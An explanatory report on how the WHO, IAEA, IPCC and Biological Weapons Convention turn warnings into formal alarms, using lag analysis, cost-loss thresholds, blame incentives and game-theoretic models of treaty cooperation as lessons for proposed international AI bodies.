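# How International Organizations Have Handled Early Warnings, from Pandemics to AI

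## Four organizations and what each may do with a warning

Governments have created international bodies to watch for dangers that cross borders. Three of these bodies and one treaty have records long enough to study. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to disease outbreaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans germ weapons but has no agency to enforce the ban. These records also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because people who propose international bodies for AI often take the IAEA or the IPCC as their model.

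A warning is a statement or observation, available at the time, that a specific harm is under way or likely. A formal alarm is an organization's official declaration of danger. The legal procedure that connects the two determines who must pass the warning on, who decides whether it is serious, and what governments must do afterwards. Some complaints that an organization reacted too late are about powers that governments never gave it.

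### The World Health Organization

Governments founded the WHO in 1948 as the United Nations agency for health. Its member states meet every year in the World Health Assembly, which approves the budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads the staff. The organization is shrinking. Its base budget for 2026 and 2027 is $4.2 billion, down from the $5.3 billion first proposed, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025). Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts* reports 8,569 regular staff in December 2025, down from 9,463 a year earlier. The United States, which has announced its withdrawal, was by far the largest contributor, providing about 18% of all funding, according to GMA Network.

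The WHO's power to raise an alarm comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on reporting outbreaks. PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a summary by the WHO's office for the Americas, traces their history. The World Health Assembly adopted them in 1969 to cover six diseases and later cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague. In 1995 it called for a revision, and the 2005 version replaced the list with a general category, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and calls for a coordinated international response. States amended the rules again in 2024, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) prints the changed articles.

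A warning normally starts with the country where the outbreak is. Its health authorities assess the event with a checklist annexed to the rules, and if the event may be a PHEIC, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The 24 hours run from the assessment, not from the first case, so a country that is slow to investigate can still meet the deadline. If the authorities know too little to complete the checklist, they "should" keep the WHO advised; before 2024 the word was "may". The WHO can also take up reports from other sources and ask the country to verify them, and it must then offer its help. If the country declines, the WHO should share what it knows with other governments when the risk is large enough to justify it. In most other circumstances it does not make a country's reports generally available until the Director-General has declared an emergency.

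Only the Director-General can decide whether there is a PHEIC. If the Director-General thinks one is under way, they must first consult the affected country. If the two agree, the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, advises on what to recommend to governments. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General then decides. The affected country can therefore delay the decision but cannot veto it. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the Director-General used the quicker route in May 2026, declaring a PHEIC over Ebola in Central Africa before the committee had met.

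The legal test for declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is loose. In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks. They found that the experts often interpreted the three PHEIC criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently, and failed to explain which ones an outbreak had met. Two committees could therefore reach different conclusions from similar evidence, and outsiders would struggle to tell why.

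Since the 2024 amendments a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", has stood above the ordinary PHEIC. It requires a communicable disease and four further conditions, all at once:

- wide spread to and within several countries, or a high risk of it;
- health systems overwhelmed, or at high risk of it;
- substantial social or economic disruption, or a high risk of it;
- a need for rapid, coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

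The words "high risk" allow a declaration before the worst has happened. But the amended articles on response treat the two tiers alike, so the upper one serves mainly as a stronger warning. For both, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as travellers and cargo, which expire after three months unless renewed. Governments may disregard them. In its 2026 Ebola statement, the WHO advised every unaffected country against closing its borders, but it could not penalize any that did.

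### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA has had two jobs from the start. Its Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956 and came into force the next year, directs the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to make sure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The second job grew into safeguards, the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards.

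Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* puts the IAEA's membership at 180 states. All of them sit in the annual General Conference, but the 35-member Board of Governors is the body that matters for warnings. The agency employs roughly 2,500 people. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, the regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million and total resources are €759 million. About €172 million of the regular budget goes to safeguards, according to the IAEA's calculation of what members owe. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries, and its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

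IAEA inspectors have a right of access that WHO officials lack. The IAEA Statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data" as needed to account for safeguarded material. Officials of the host country may accompany them but may not delay them. Inspectors who find a breach must report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the country to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

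On paper, each step leads automatically to the next, because the drafters wrote "shall" throughout, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out. The weak point is the non-compliance finding, the Board's decision that a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board decides by majority vote, its members are governments with allies and rivals, and no article sets a deadline. It can make the finding and report it to the Security Council at the same meeting or at separate ones, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. The Express Tribune (2026) dates a finding against Iran to June 2025. The Board did not send it to the Security Council until September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports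 Iran to Security Council* (2026).

The Board's own penalties are slight. It can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. A country that built its programme without the agency's help loses little from these penalties. Binding measures, such as sanctions, have to come from the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision.

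### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988 to give political leaders regular assessments of climate science. Its 195 member governments decide by consensus. Only 90 of them sent delegates to its October 2025 session, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026). A small secretariat in Geneva organizes the work, and thousands of scientists do it unpaid.

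The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, and its budget is tiny beside the other two. In 2025 it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs from its trust fund and received 3.8 million (IPCC, 2026). If contributions stay at that level and spending follows the plan, the fund will be empty by the end of 2028, a year before the current round of reports is due to finish. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave, and the IPCC replied that any UN member can still participate, with or without a formal announcement.

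The IPCC draws its evidence from published research. It does no monitoring of its own, and no event triggers a warning from it. Under procedures last amended in 2013 (IPCC, 2013), governments agree on the outline of a report and, along with observer organizations, propose authors. An elected bureau of scientists selects authors from those proposed. Outside experts review the authors' first draft for at least six weeks, and then experts and governments review the revised draft for at least eight weeks. The two reviews take at least fourteen weeks in total unless the panel shortens them.

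The last stage is approval of the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials and journalists read. Government delegates approve it line by line while the authors check that each sentence agrees with the chapters. The chapters themselves need only acceptance, which doesn't involve negotiating the wording. For the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of a whole assessment round, the procedures allow five to seven working days to agree on a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of thirty to fifty. The IPCC (2024) argues that the process makes the statements clearer and gives the report its authority. Delegates cannot easily dismiss a summary after agreeing to every line, but any one of them can delay approval of a line.

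Reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change must be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". Authors may describe what a given emissions path would lead to, but may not tell governments which path to choose. Full assessments appear every five to seven years, and the panel has no procedure for declaring an emergency in between. Its nearest equivalent to a formal alarm is the approved summary of an assessment.

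### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and counts 189 parties, which undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The parties review the treaty at a conference every five years, and a unit of a few officials handles its paperwork. There is no director, governing board or inspectorate, and the parties share the cost of the meetings and the unit. They began negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty in the 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group has been trying again since the 2022 review conference, and it too decides by consensus.

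Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another of making germ weapons has two options. Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Article VI allows any party to complain to the Security Council, which may investigate, and the other parties promise to cooperate if it does. The complaint should contain "all possible evidence confirming its validity" (quoted in United Nations, 2004). This evidence is hard to supply because the treaty has no inspectors, so the accuser has to rely on its own intelligence services. The accused may also hold a veto on the Security Council.

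Russia tried both routes in 2022 with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* reports that the consultative meeting reached no consensus. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, calls the request for a Security Council investigation unprecedented and reports that members found the evidence unconvincing and voted the proposal down. The treaty lets states raise an accusation but provides no neutral body to establish whether it is true.

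### Who forecasts, who detects and who can compel

| Body | Forecasts harm | Detects events | Who issues the formal alarm | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Only the near future of a known outbreak | Yes, mostly through countries' own reports | The Director-General | None |
| IAEA | No | Yes, through its own inspectors | The Board, by majority vote | Slight; the Security Council can impose sanctions |
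| IPCC | Yes, decades ahead | No | Governments, by consensus with the authors | None |
| BWC | No | No | Nobody | Only through the Security Council |

Of the four, only the IPCC regularly makes long-range predictions, and it is also the slowest to report. The IAEA looks for breaches that have already happened, but it may find one years before a bomb exists, so its findings can also serve as forecasts. The right-hand column needs qualifying because the duty to notify outbreaks and the ban on germ weapons are legally binding but carry no penalty, so compliance depends on governments wanting to keep the rules or fearing what others will think if they break them.

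### Three lags

"Too late" can refer to any of three delays. The detection lag is the time from the start of an event to the first warning that reaches the organization. The decision lag runs from that warning to the formal alarm. The response lag runs from the formal alarm to substantial government action.

Suppose that a new disease starts to spread on 1 March, the WHO first hears of it on 22 March, the Director-General declares a PHEIC on 1 April, and governments begin to act in earnest on 1 May. The detection lag is 21 days, the decision lag is 10 and the response lag is 30. If cases double every five days and nothing slows them, the outbreak grows fourfold during the decision lag and 64-fold during the response lag. In this example, an earlier declaration would help, but much less than a faster response from governments.

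Different parties are responsible for each lag. Detection depends on local doctors and on whether their government reports what they find, or on whether inspectors are allowed in. The decision lag depends on the organization, or on the governments that vote on its board. Only governments can shorten the response lag, and none of the four organizations sets them a deadline for it. Written time limits are rare. The IHR set limits of 24 and 48 hours, the IAEA Statute has only words such as "forthwith" and "reasonable time", and the IPCC's rules set minimum periods instead of maximum ones.

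The scheme fits some cases badly. An outbreak starts with a first patient, even if that person is identified only later, but climate change has no start date. Under the BWC the decision lag never ends, because nobody can issue a formal alarm. Deciding what counts as "substantial action" also takes judgment, and a critic who dates it from the first travel advice will get a much shorter response lag than one who dates it from school closures.

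### Three traps in judging a record

Hindsight is the most familiar mistake in judging how a warning was handled. Once an epidemic has killed thousands, the early message that mentioned it looks unmistakable, and people forget the many similar messages that came to nothing. A fair judgment uses only the information decision-makers had at the time. For the Ebola declaration of May 2026, they had reports of eight laboratory-confirmed cases in one province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two more in Uganda, and 246 suspected cases, along with an admission that nobody knew how far the virus had spread.

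Counting only disasters is also misleading. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 will grow into serious harm, and raises the alarm over 99 reports, including 9 of those 10. It has warned of 90% of the disasters, but only about 9% of its alarms were right. A verdict on the agency needs both figures. The review by Mullen and colleagues partly meets this need, because it covers outbreaks for which the experts advised against a declaration as well as those for which they favoured one. It still leaves out every outbreak that never came before a committee.

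The hardest problem in judging warnings is that a successful one can look wrong. If governments heed an alarm and prevent the harm, the record shows an alarm with no disaster after it. The usual definition of a false alarm, a formal alarm about a harm that turns out much smaller than feared, covers both mistaken forecasts and averted dangers. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a large-scale example. Many commentators feared that biological weapons would become widespread, and over half a century they did not. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a bulletin by the treaty-watcher Richard Guthrie, gives the convention a major part of the credit. Armies may also have concluded that germs make poor weapons, in which case the fears were exaggerated from the start. The six findings of nuclear non-compliance by 2022 are similarly hard to interpret, because the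 list would be short whether inspections deterred cheating or missed it.

Two checks can reduce the doubt but not remove it. One is to compare places that acted on a warning with similar places that ignored it. This is often possible with epidemics but hardly ever with treaties that nearly every country has joined. The other is to ask whether governments' measures were large and early enough to explain why the harm did not happen.

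## The view that weak signals and cautious organizations cause delay

Two related explanations defend at least part of a long decision lag, even when it looks inexcusable after a disaster. Warnings may be unclear until the event has happened, and organizations may have their own reasons to wait, including the blame that falls on whoever raises a false alarm. When the evidence is ambiguous, officials have a choice, and habit and self-interest push them towards waiting.

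### Signals and noise

The classic case is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted Japan's moves, so some critics blamed negligent commanders and others suspected a plot by the President. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, gave a less dramatic explanation based on the difference between signals, the signs that pointed to this attack, and noise, the far more numerous signs that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Some signals disappeared in the noise, slow bureaucratic channels delayed others, and secrecy kept others from people who needed them. People could confidently tell signals from noise only after the attack, once they knew what to look for.

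One weak signal leaves officials with much uncertainty. If they put the chance of an attack this month at 1%, and then receive a report that is five times as likely to arrive if an attack is coming as if none is, their estimate should rise to about 5%. A second, independent report of the same strength takes it to 20%, and a third to 56%. But if all three reports come from one informant, they count as one, and the estimate stays at 5%. Blum and Paté-Cornell, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a formal model of this kind, in which an analyst updates the odds as signals arrive and must choose between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. They argue that even the Japanese fleet's radio silence was informative, which suggests that careful analysts can learn more from weak signals than Wohlstetter's account implies.

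Officials face the same ambiguity at the start of an outbreak. In early 2020, WHO experts wanted more local data before judging the pandemic risk of the new coronavirus, according to *Popper's Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction*.

Betts (1978) went further than Wohlstetter, arguing in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence stays ambiguous and reforms made after one failure fade before the next. He mostly blamed leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", and thought the usual remedies created new problems.

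Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, American officials disregarded signs of an attack because finished assessments had played down the chance of war. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974 they made the opposite mistake, following the latest raw reports at the expense of finished assessments. A rule to trust raw reports more would have helped in 1973 but hurt in 1974. After the 1973 war, reformers in Israel proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry and a central evaluation unit. American agencies had also missed the war, even though the United States had already tried an equivalent of each.

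### Why organizations wait

Bureaucracies rely on rules and specialists, which make them competent at familiar tasks but slow to notice what the rules leave out. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, call an organization dysfunctional when its behaviour undermines its stated goals, and reserve "pathology" for dysfunction that comes from its own bureaucratic culture. Their examples concern peacekeeping, refugees and lending, but each of the five mechanisms they describe as producing pathologies has a plausible counterpart in early warning.

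Rules can become ends in themselves. UN officials came to treat elections as the measure of a successful mission, and in Bosnia the vote ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent. An alarm procedure can fail in a similar way. IFPRI, a research institute on food policy, notes that the protocol for declaring a famine requires data that armed conflict often stops anyone from collecting, so the declaration may come late in the places that most need it.

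Bureaucracies also apply general formulas to particular cases. In the Asian financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund prescribed roughly the same policies as it had in Latin America, and later admitted that it had made the crisis worse. Similarly, an agency that expects every outbreak to follow the usual course can misread an unusual one.

Barnett and Finnemore take a third mechanism, the normalization of deviance, from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Small exceptions to a safety rule accumulate until nobody thinks of them as risky. In a warning system, the equivalent is a level of danger that staff no longer notice. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, quotes an aid worker as saying that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year".

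The last two mechanisms concern people inside the organization. Specialists who share the same training may go uncorrected for years when outsiders can hardly measure their success. Barnett and Finnemore cite the conferences that followed the UN's mission in Somalia in the 1990s, which organizers arranged to keep anything embarrassing from coming out. Departments can also disagree about the organization's mission. At the UN refugee agency, protection officers defended refugees' right not to return to danger, while regional bureaus were more willing to accept risky returns that suited governments. Similarly, disease experts or inspectors who want to speak out may face colleagues whose job is to keep the country cooperative.

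A vague mission, weak feedback and a strong professional culture make such behaviour more likely. Feedback is especially weak for bodies that watch for rare disasters, which get few chances to learn whether their judgment was sound.

The theory explains how delay can arise but gives little indication of how often it does. Barnett and Finnemore call the connection probabilistic, knew of no study of normalized deviance in an international organization's decisions, and accept that governments' demands may override internal culture. The mechanisms are also so broad that one of them could fit almost any late alarm. Some could even cause haste, as when a routine triggers an alarm that nobody has thought about. Fear of blame gives a more precise prediction because it works in one direction and its effect can be calculated.

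### The cost-loss rule

Judging whether an official waited too long requires a standard for when to act. Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule, under which an alarm is worth raising when p × L is greater than C. Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss that the alarm would avert, and C is the cost of the alarm and the precautions that follow it. The threshold probability is therefore C/L.

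Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Responding to a shout costs six villagers an hour's work each, worth $10 per person, or $60 in total. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each causes a loss of $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, the ratio of the cost to the loss. Even if he judged every probability correctly, as many as 90% of his shouts could be false.

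Bailey cites famine relief estimates that early action against a drought in Southern Ethiopia costs $209 million, while an emergency response costs $1,614 million. Early action includes buying livestock before the animals weaken and feeding the remaining herds. If it makes the emergency response unnecessary, C is $209 million, L is $1,614 million and the threshold is 13%.

If the chance of a crisis is 20%, waiting costs $323 million on average (0.2 × $1,614 million) and acting costs $209 million. Acting every time is cheaper, even though the spending proves unnecessary in about eight seasons out of ten.

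The threshold is sensitive to the estimates. It is 33% in the Wajir district of Kenya, where early action costs $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. In Southern Ethiopia, it would double to 26% if early action averted only half the cost of the emergency. Every threshold would be lower if these sums included the deaths that early action prevents.

### How blame raises the threshold

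Officials do not suffer the consequences of delay themselves. Drawing on interviews with 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early-warning bodies, Bailey found that donor officials feared "wasted" money far more than money that arrived late. A superior could easily trace a needless payment to the person who approved it, while responsibility for a famine was spread across many donors, none of which could have prevented it alone. One interviewee said that asking for early money meant asking officials "to put their jobs on the line".

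The same formula can include blame. F is the blame an official expects for a false alarm and M is the blame for a missed disaster, both converted into money. Raising the alarm now costs C + (1 − p) × F, and silence costs p × (L + M), so raising the alarm is worthwhile when p exceeds (C + F) / (L + F + M). If F is $600 million and M is $100 million, figures invented for illustration, the threshold in Southern Ethiopia rises from 13% to 35%. The official then stays silent at a probability of 20%, even though acting is clearly cheaper when blame is left out.

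Bailey warns that the public may mistake a prevented famine for a false alarm. That would make matters worse, because the official would be blamed for acting whether or not the danger was real. The table gives the thresholds for both situations.

| What the official weighs | The public recognizes a prevented famine | A prevented famine looks like a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting and cost of waiting | 13% | 13% |
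| Both costs, plus blame | 35% | 47% |
| Blame alone | 86% | No probability is high enough |

Blaming officials equally for false alarms and misses still makes them too slow when the potential harm is large and precautions are cheap. An official who considers only blame, and expects as much for a false alarm as for a miss, will wait until the danger is more likely than not. To keep the threshold for acting at 13%, critics would have to blame a miss nearly seven times as much as a false alarm.

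Some of this reluctance serves the public, though, because false alarms reduce credibility. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did that October, but none came in May. Betts reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, could then no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he failed to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, links the WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014 partly to routines it adopted after the "false alarm" over influenza in 2009. Scientists who understate their findings may be protecting their credibility too.

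Roulston and Smith calculated how likely an event should be before a forecaster warns of it, assuming that people obey warnings less often when the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. In their simplest case, where precautions cost very little and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the best threshold is about 58%. That is close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

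This defence of caution is weaker for catastrophes. When high-probability forecasts were rare and the audience was very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut average costs by less than 5%. The link between false alarms and obedience was also assumed, and Roulston and Smith say researchers understand it poorly. They recommend publishing probabilities so that each user can apply their own threshold, which a yes-or-no declaration of emergency does not allow.

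### Explicit warnings that officials ignored

The main objection is that officials often had clear warnings on record and did nothing. Before the UN declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011, two monitoring bodies had issued 78 bulletins and given more than 50 briefings in under a year, but funding hardly changed. In the month after the declaration, donors provided more than they had in the previous seven months. Donor agencies did not have to interpret weak signals themselves, because specialists had already done so.

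Defenders of the officials reply that the record also includes ignored warnings that proved false. Betts repeats the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues predicted war every year, and each time he denied it. He is supposed to have said, "I was only wrong twice." The aid worker's remark about the red map supports this reply, since a warning repeated every year gives little reason to act in any particular year.

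Under the cost-loss rule, finding some false warnings isn't enough to defend donors who delay. With a threshold of 13%, they should respond as long as about one warning in eight proves right, so their defenders would need to show roughly seven false warnings for every true one. *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey, 2013) found that famine forecasters had a good record of predicting crises but a poor record of prompting action. The Foreign Office researcher's boast also looks weak, because two wars in 47 years is about 4% a year, and a 4% chance of a world war would justify expensive precautions.

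The reply is more convincing for surprise attacks and new diseases, where cases differ so much that past warnings provide only a rough estimate of the success rate. For famine, the view explains at most part of the delay. Bailey himself concluded that political decisions by donor governments mattered more than the incentives of their officials.

### What the view predicts

If weak signals cause delay, better monitoring should shorten it. The detection lag should fall first, and then the decision lag wherever officials are waiting for confirmation. More reports alone won't help, since they also bring more noise. Monitoring has to produce evidence that can distinguish a real danger from a false alarm, such as a laboratory test or an inspection. Famine warning systems improved greatly over three decades, but delay persisted, which counts against this prediction. Betts also doubted such remedies.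 The CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, agrees with his criticism of people who expect better analytic procedures to prevent failure.

Another remedy is to act on less certainty. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article on American military planning, argues for plans that leaders can begin on ambiguous evidence. Bailey proposes something similar for famine, with small "no regret" measures at the first warning and larger ones as the evidence gets stronger. This could work because, under the cost-loss rule, a first step that costs $10 million and averts $200 million of losses is worth taking whenever the probability of the crisis is above 5%.

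If fear of blame causes delay, protecting officials who raise a reasonable alarm should shorten it. Bailey recommends giving them "institutional cover" and requiring written reasons for every decision, including decisions not to respond. Written reasons make inaction as easy to trace as action, so officials face more blame for missing a real threat. He points to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which operate almost without error and encourage staff to report concerns before they are certain. But an air traffic controller soon learns whether a concern was justified, while an official who warns of a pandemic may never find out, so the approach may not work well for such warnings.

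The blame explanation also predicts that an organization will raise its next alarm later after critics attack it for a false one, and earlier after they attack it for missing a real threat. Long delays when the evidence was plain and the responsible official had little reason to fear blame would count against both explanations.

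## The view that governments cause delay, and the case for rules agreed in advance

Unclear evidence and fear of blame cannot explain every delay. In some cases, the most likely cause is the governments that had to act. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies identified the likely invasion and its timing, the government published much of the evidence, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning. The policy response still fell short of the warning, according to *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief that draws on its author's experience in the run-up to the war.

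Governments can lengthen the decision lag as well as the response lag, because they control the organizations that raise formal alarms.

### How governments control an organization

Political scientists describe this control with principal-agent theory. The member states, as the principal, hand a task to the organization's staff, their agent, who usually know more about the work and may have other aims. Much of this research concerns the risk that staff will escape control and use their freedom to enlarge their budgets. Barnett and Finnemore's account of bureaucratic pathology also treats independence as a source of trouble.

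Lall argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) that governments are a larger problem than the officials who work for them. Officials who want more money or influence usually do best when their organization performs well, and many share its aims. Before an organization exists, each government expects to gain from common rules, but later events can make it want an exception. A government might sincerely favour quick outbreak alarms and still oppose one that would drive away its tourists.

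Governments that are large contributors can act on such wishes by withholding funds. Member states also choose the WHO's Director-General and vote on the IAEA's Board, which took about fifteen months to refer Iran to the Security Council.

Lall's clearest example is the World Food Board, which staff at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) proposed in 1946. The board would have held a food reserve for emergencies, but the major Western food producers, led by the United States, vetoed it because they feared it would lower farm prices.

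Government interference is often harder to see than a veto. Officials who expect a government to punish them may stay quiet without being told to, and the organization will then look timid in the record, with no sign of outside pressure. Evidence that an organization hesitated is therefore not enough to determine whether its own culture or its members caused the delay.

### The gap between warning and response

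*The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examines why governments may do nothing after a warning of conflict. A leader who takes a warning seriously must decide how to respond, and if every option is expensive or unpopular, it is easier to doubt the warning or ask for more information. Some of the uncertainty that officials cite after a disaster may therefore have resulted from their reluctance to act, rather than caused it.

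The gap remains nearly three decades later. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response* reports that even robust conflict warning systems rarely lead to timely political action, and that few have a set of preventive measures attached.

Natural disasters offer a cleaner test, because everyone knows they have happened and weak signals cannot explain why some governments respond sooner than others. Fuchs and Siewers (2025), in *The Speed of Aid*, studied the daily aid decisions of 43 donor countries after 516 sudden disasters between 2000 and 2022. Donors decided faster when they had stronger strategic interests. They also followed one another, and reacted faster to donors that competed with them more for the same export and import markets. The study covers relief after the event, though, and governments may behave differently when the harm is only a forecast.

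### Why states that agree on a danger may still not act

Governments can fail to act even when they all believe a warning and want to prevent the harm. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a model of treaties to show how this can happen. Because no higher authority can compel states to join or comply, a treaty in the model must be self-enforcing, meaning that no state gains by staying out or breaking its promises.

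Suppose 100 identical states face a shared danger. Each can take a precaution that costs 9.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If z states act, each state that acts ends up with z − 9.5 and each state that doesn't ends up with z. A state that acts alone loses 8.5, so no state will act alone.

In Barrett's model, states first choose whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to act, while each outsider decides for itself. Barrett assumes that members always do what they have agreed, so the only difficulty is getting states to join.

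| States that act | Net gain to each of them | Net gain to each of the others | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 9 | 814.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 905 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 11 | 995.5 |
| 100 | 90.5 | – | 9,050 |

A treaty with ten members is stable. If one member leaves, the other nine would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing instead of the 0.5 it got as a member. An outsider has no reason to join either, because it already gets 10 and would get only 1.5 as the eleventh member.

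A treaty among all 100 states is not stable. A state that leaves saves 9.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 that its own precaution gave it, so its gain rises from 90.5 to 99. The other 99 could threaten to stop as well, but each would lose 89.5 by stopping, so the departing state knows they won't. Every member has the same incentive to leave until only ten are left. Ten states acting produce a tenth of the gain that all 100 could have had. In general, the stable membership is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit.

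The larger treaty still fails in a second version of the model, in which states meet repeatedly. When one state cheats, the others stop acting for a round while the cheat makes amends by acting. In a world of ten states, each punisher gets a payoff of 1 in that round, compared with 0.5 for forgiving at once, so the threat is believable. In a world of 100, punishing brings 1 and forgiving brings 90.5. Diplomats can always reopen talks, so they would forgive, and a state tempted to cheat can predict this.

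Barrett finds that broad treaties survive only when they achieve little. If the precaution costs 99.5 instead of 9.5, all 100 states join, because if any one left, the effort would no longer be worth its cost to the rest. But each state gains only 0.5 from the treaty.

The model does not include warnings, but a warning can be represented as new information about the value of precautions. If scientists show that the danger is twice as bad, the benefit of each precaution to every state doubles to 2. The stable membership then falls from ten to five, because five states acting together are now enough to make it worthwhile for each of them. The total gain rises only from 905 to 952.5, while the gain available from full cooperation more than doubles, to 19,050. On this reasoning, a better forecast or an earlier formal alarm achieves little unless it convinces each state that acting would be worthwhile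 even if no other state acted, which would require a benefit above 9.5.

### Cheap substitutes and trade penalties

If technology lowers the cost of acting to 0.9, every state acts without a treaty, because its own benefit of 1 exceeds the cost. But a smaller reduction can make things worse. At a cost of 4.5, only five states join the treaty, and the total gain drops from 905 to 477.5. Barrett thinks the ozone layer was close to the first case, because industrial countries stood to gain so much from banning the damaging chemicals that each would have wanted to do so even if no other country did.

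Trade penalties encourage states to join a treaty by making them worse off if they stay out. An outsider saves 8.5 by not joining a treaty that already has ten or more members, so a penalty above 8.5 would bring it in. Suppose each member's boycott reduces an outsider's payoff by 0.2 and doesn't affect the member's own. Ten members can impose a loss of only 2, but 43 can impose 8.6, enough to make every remaining state better off joining. If the treaty takes effect only after 43 states ratify it, it will start with enough members for the boycott to work. Barrett credits trade sanctions with deterring free-riding under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate had no equivalent. Real boycotts also hurt the countries that impose them, so members may not carry them out.

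Barrett acknowledges that real states are not identical, and one large, exposed state may gain enough to act alone. Free-riding also explains slow action on climate better than it explains a slow response to an epidemic. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions help everyone regardless of who makes them, but much of the benefit of hospital beds or vaccine stocks stays in the country that pays for them. The donors that Fuchs and Siewers studied did not behave like free-riders. When another country gave aid, they hurried to follow instead of holding back, presumably because aid also brings influence.

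### Committing governments before the danger arrives

Supporters of better rules can accept that governments are reluctant, but they argue that governments should be bound before anyone knows whom the next danger will hurt. This hope rests on research into how states design institutions. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assume that states build institutions to further their own goals. They compare institutions by who may join, which issues they cover, how much a central body does, who controls decisions and how easily the arrangements can adapt. States vary these features to suit the problem, such as a strong temptation to cheat or a large number of countries.

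Two observations support agreeing on rules early. First, uncertainty about the state of the world can, under some conditions, make cooperation easier. A government can judge a reporting rule on its merits when it doesn't know whether the next epidemic will start at home or abroad, but once it has an outbreak, it knows how the rule will hurt it. Second, institutions are hard to change, so a rule can outlast the circumstances that produced it. Japan and Germany, for example, have never managed to reverse the decision of 1944–45 that kept them off the list of permanent Security Council members.

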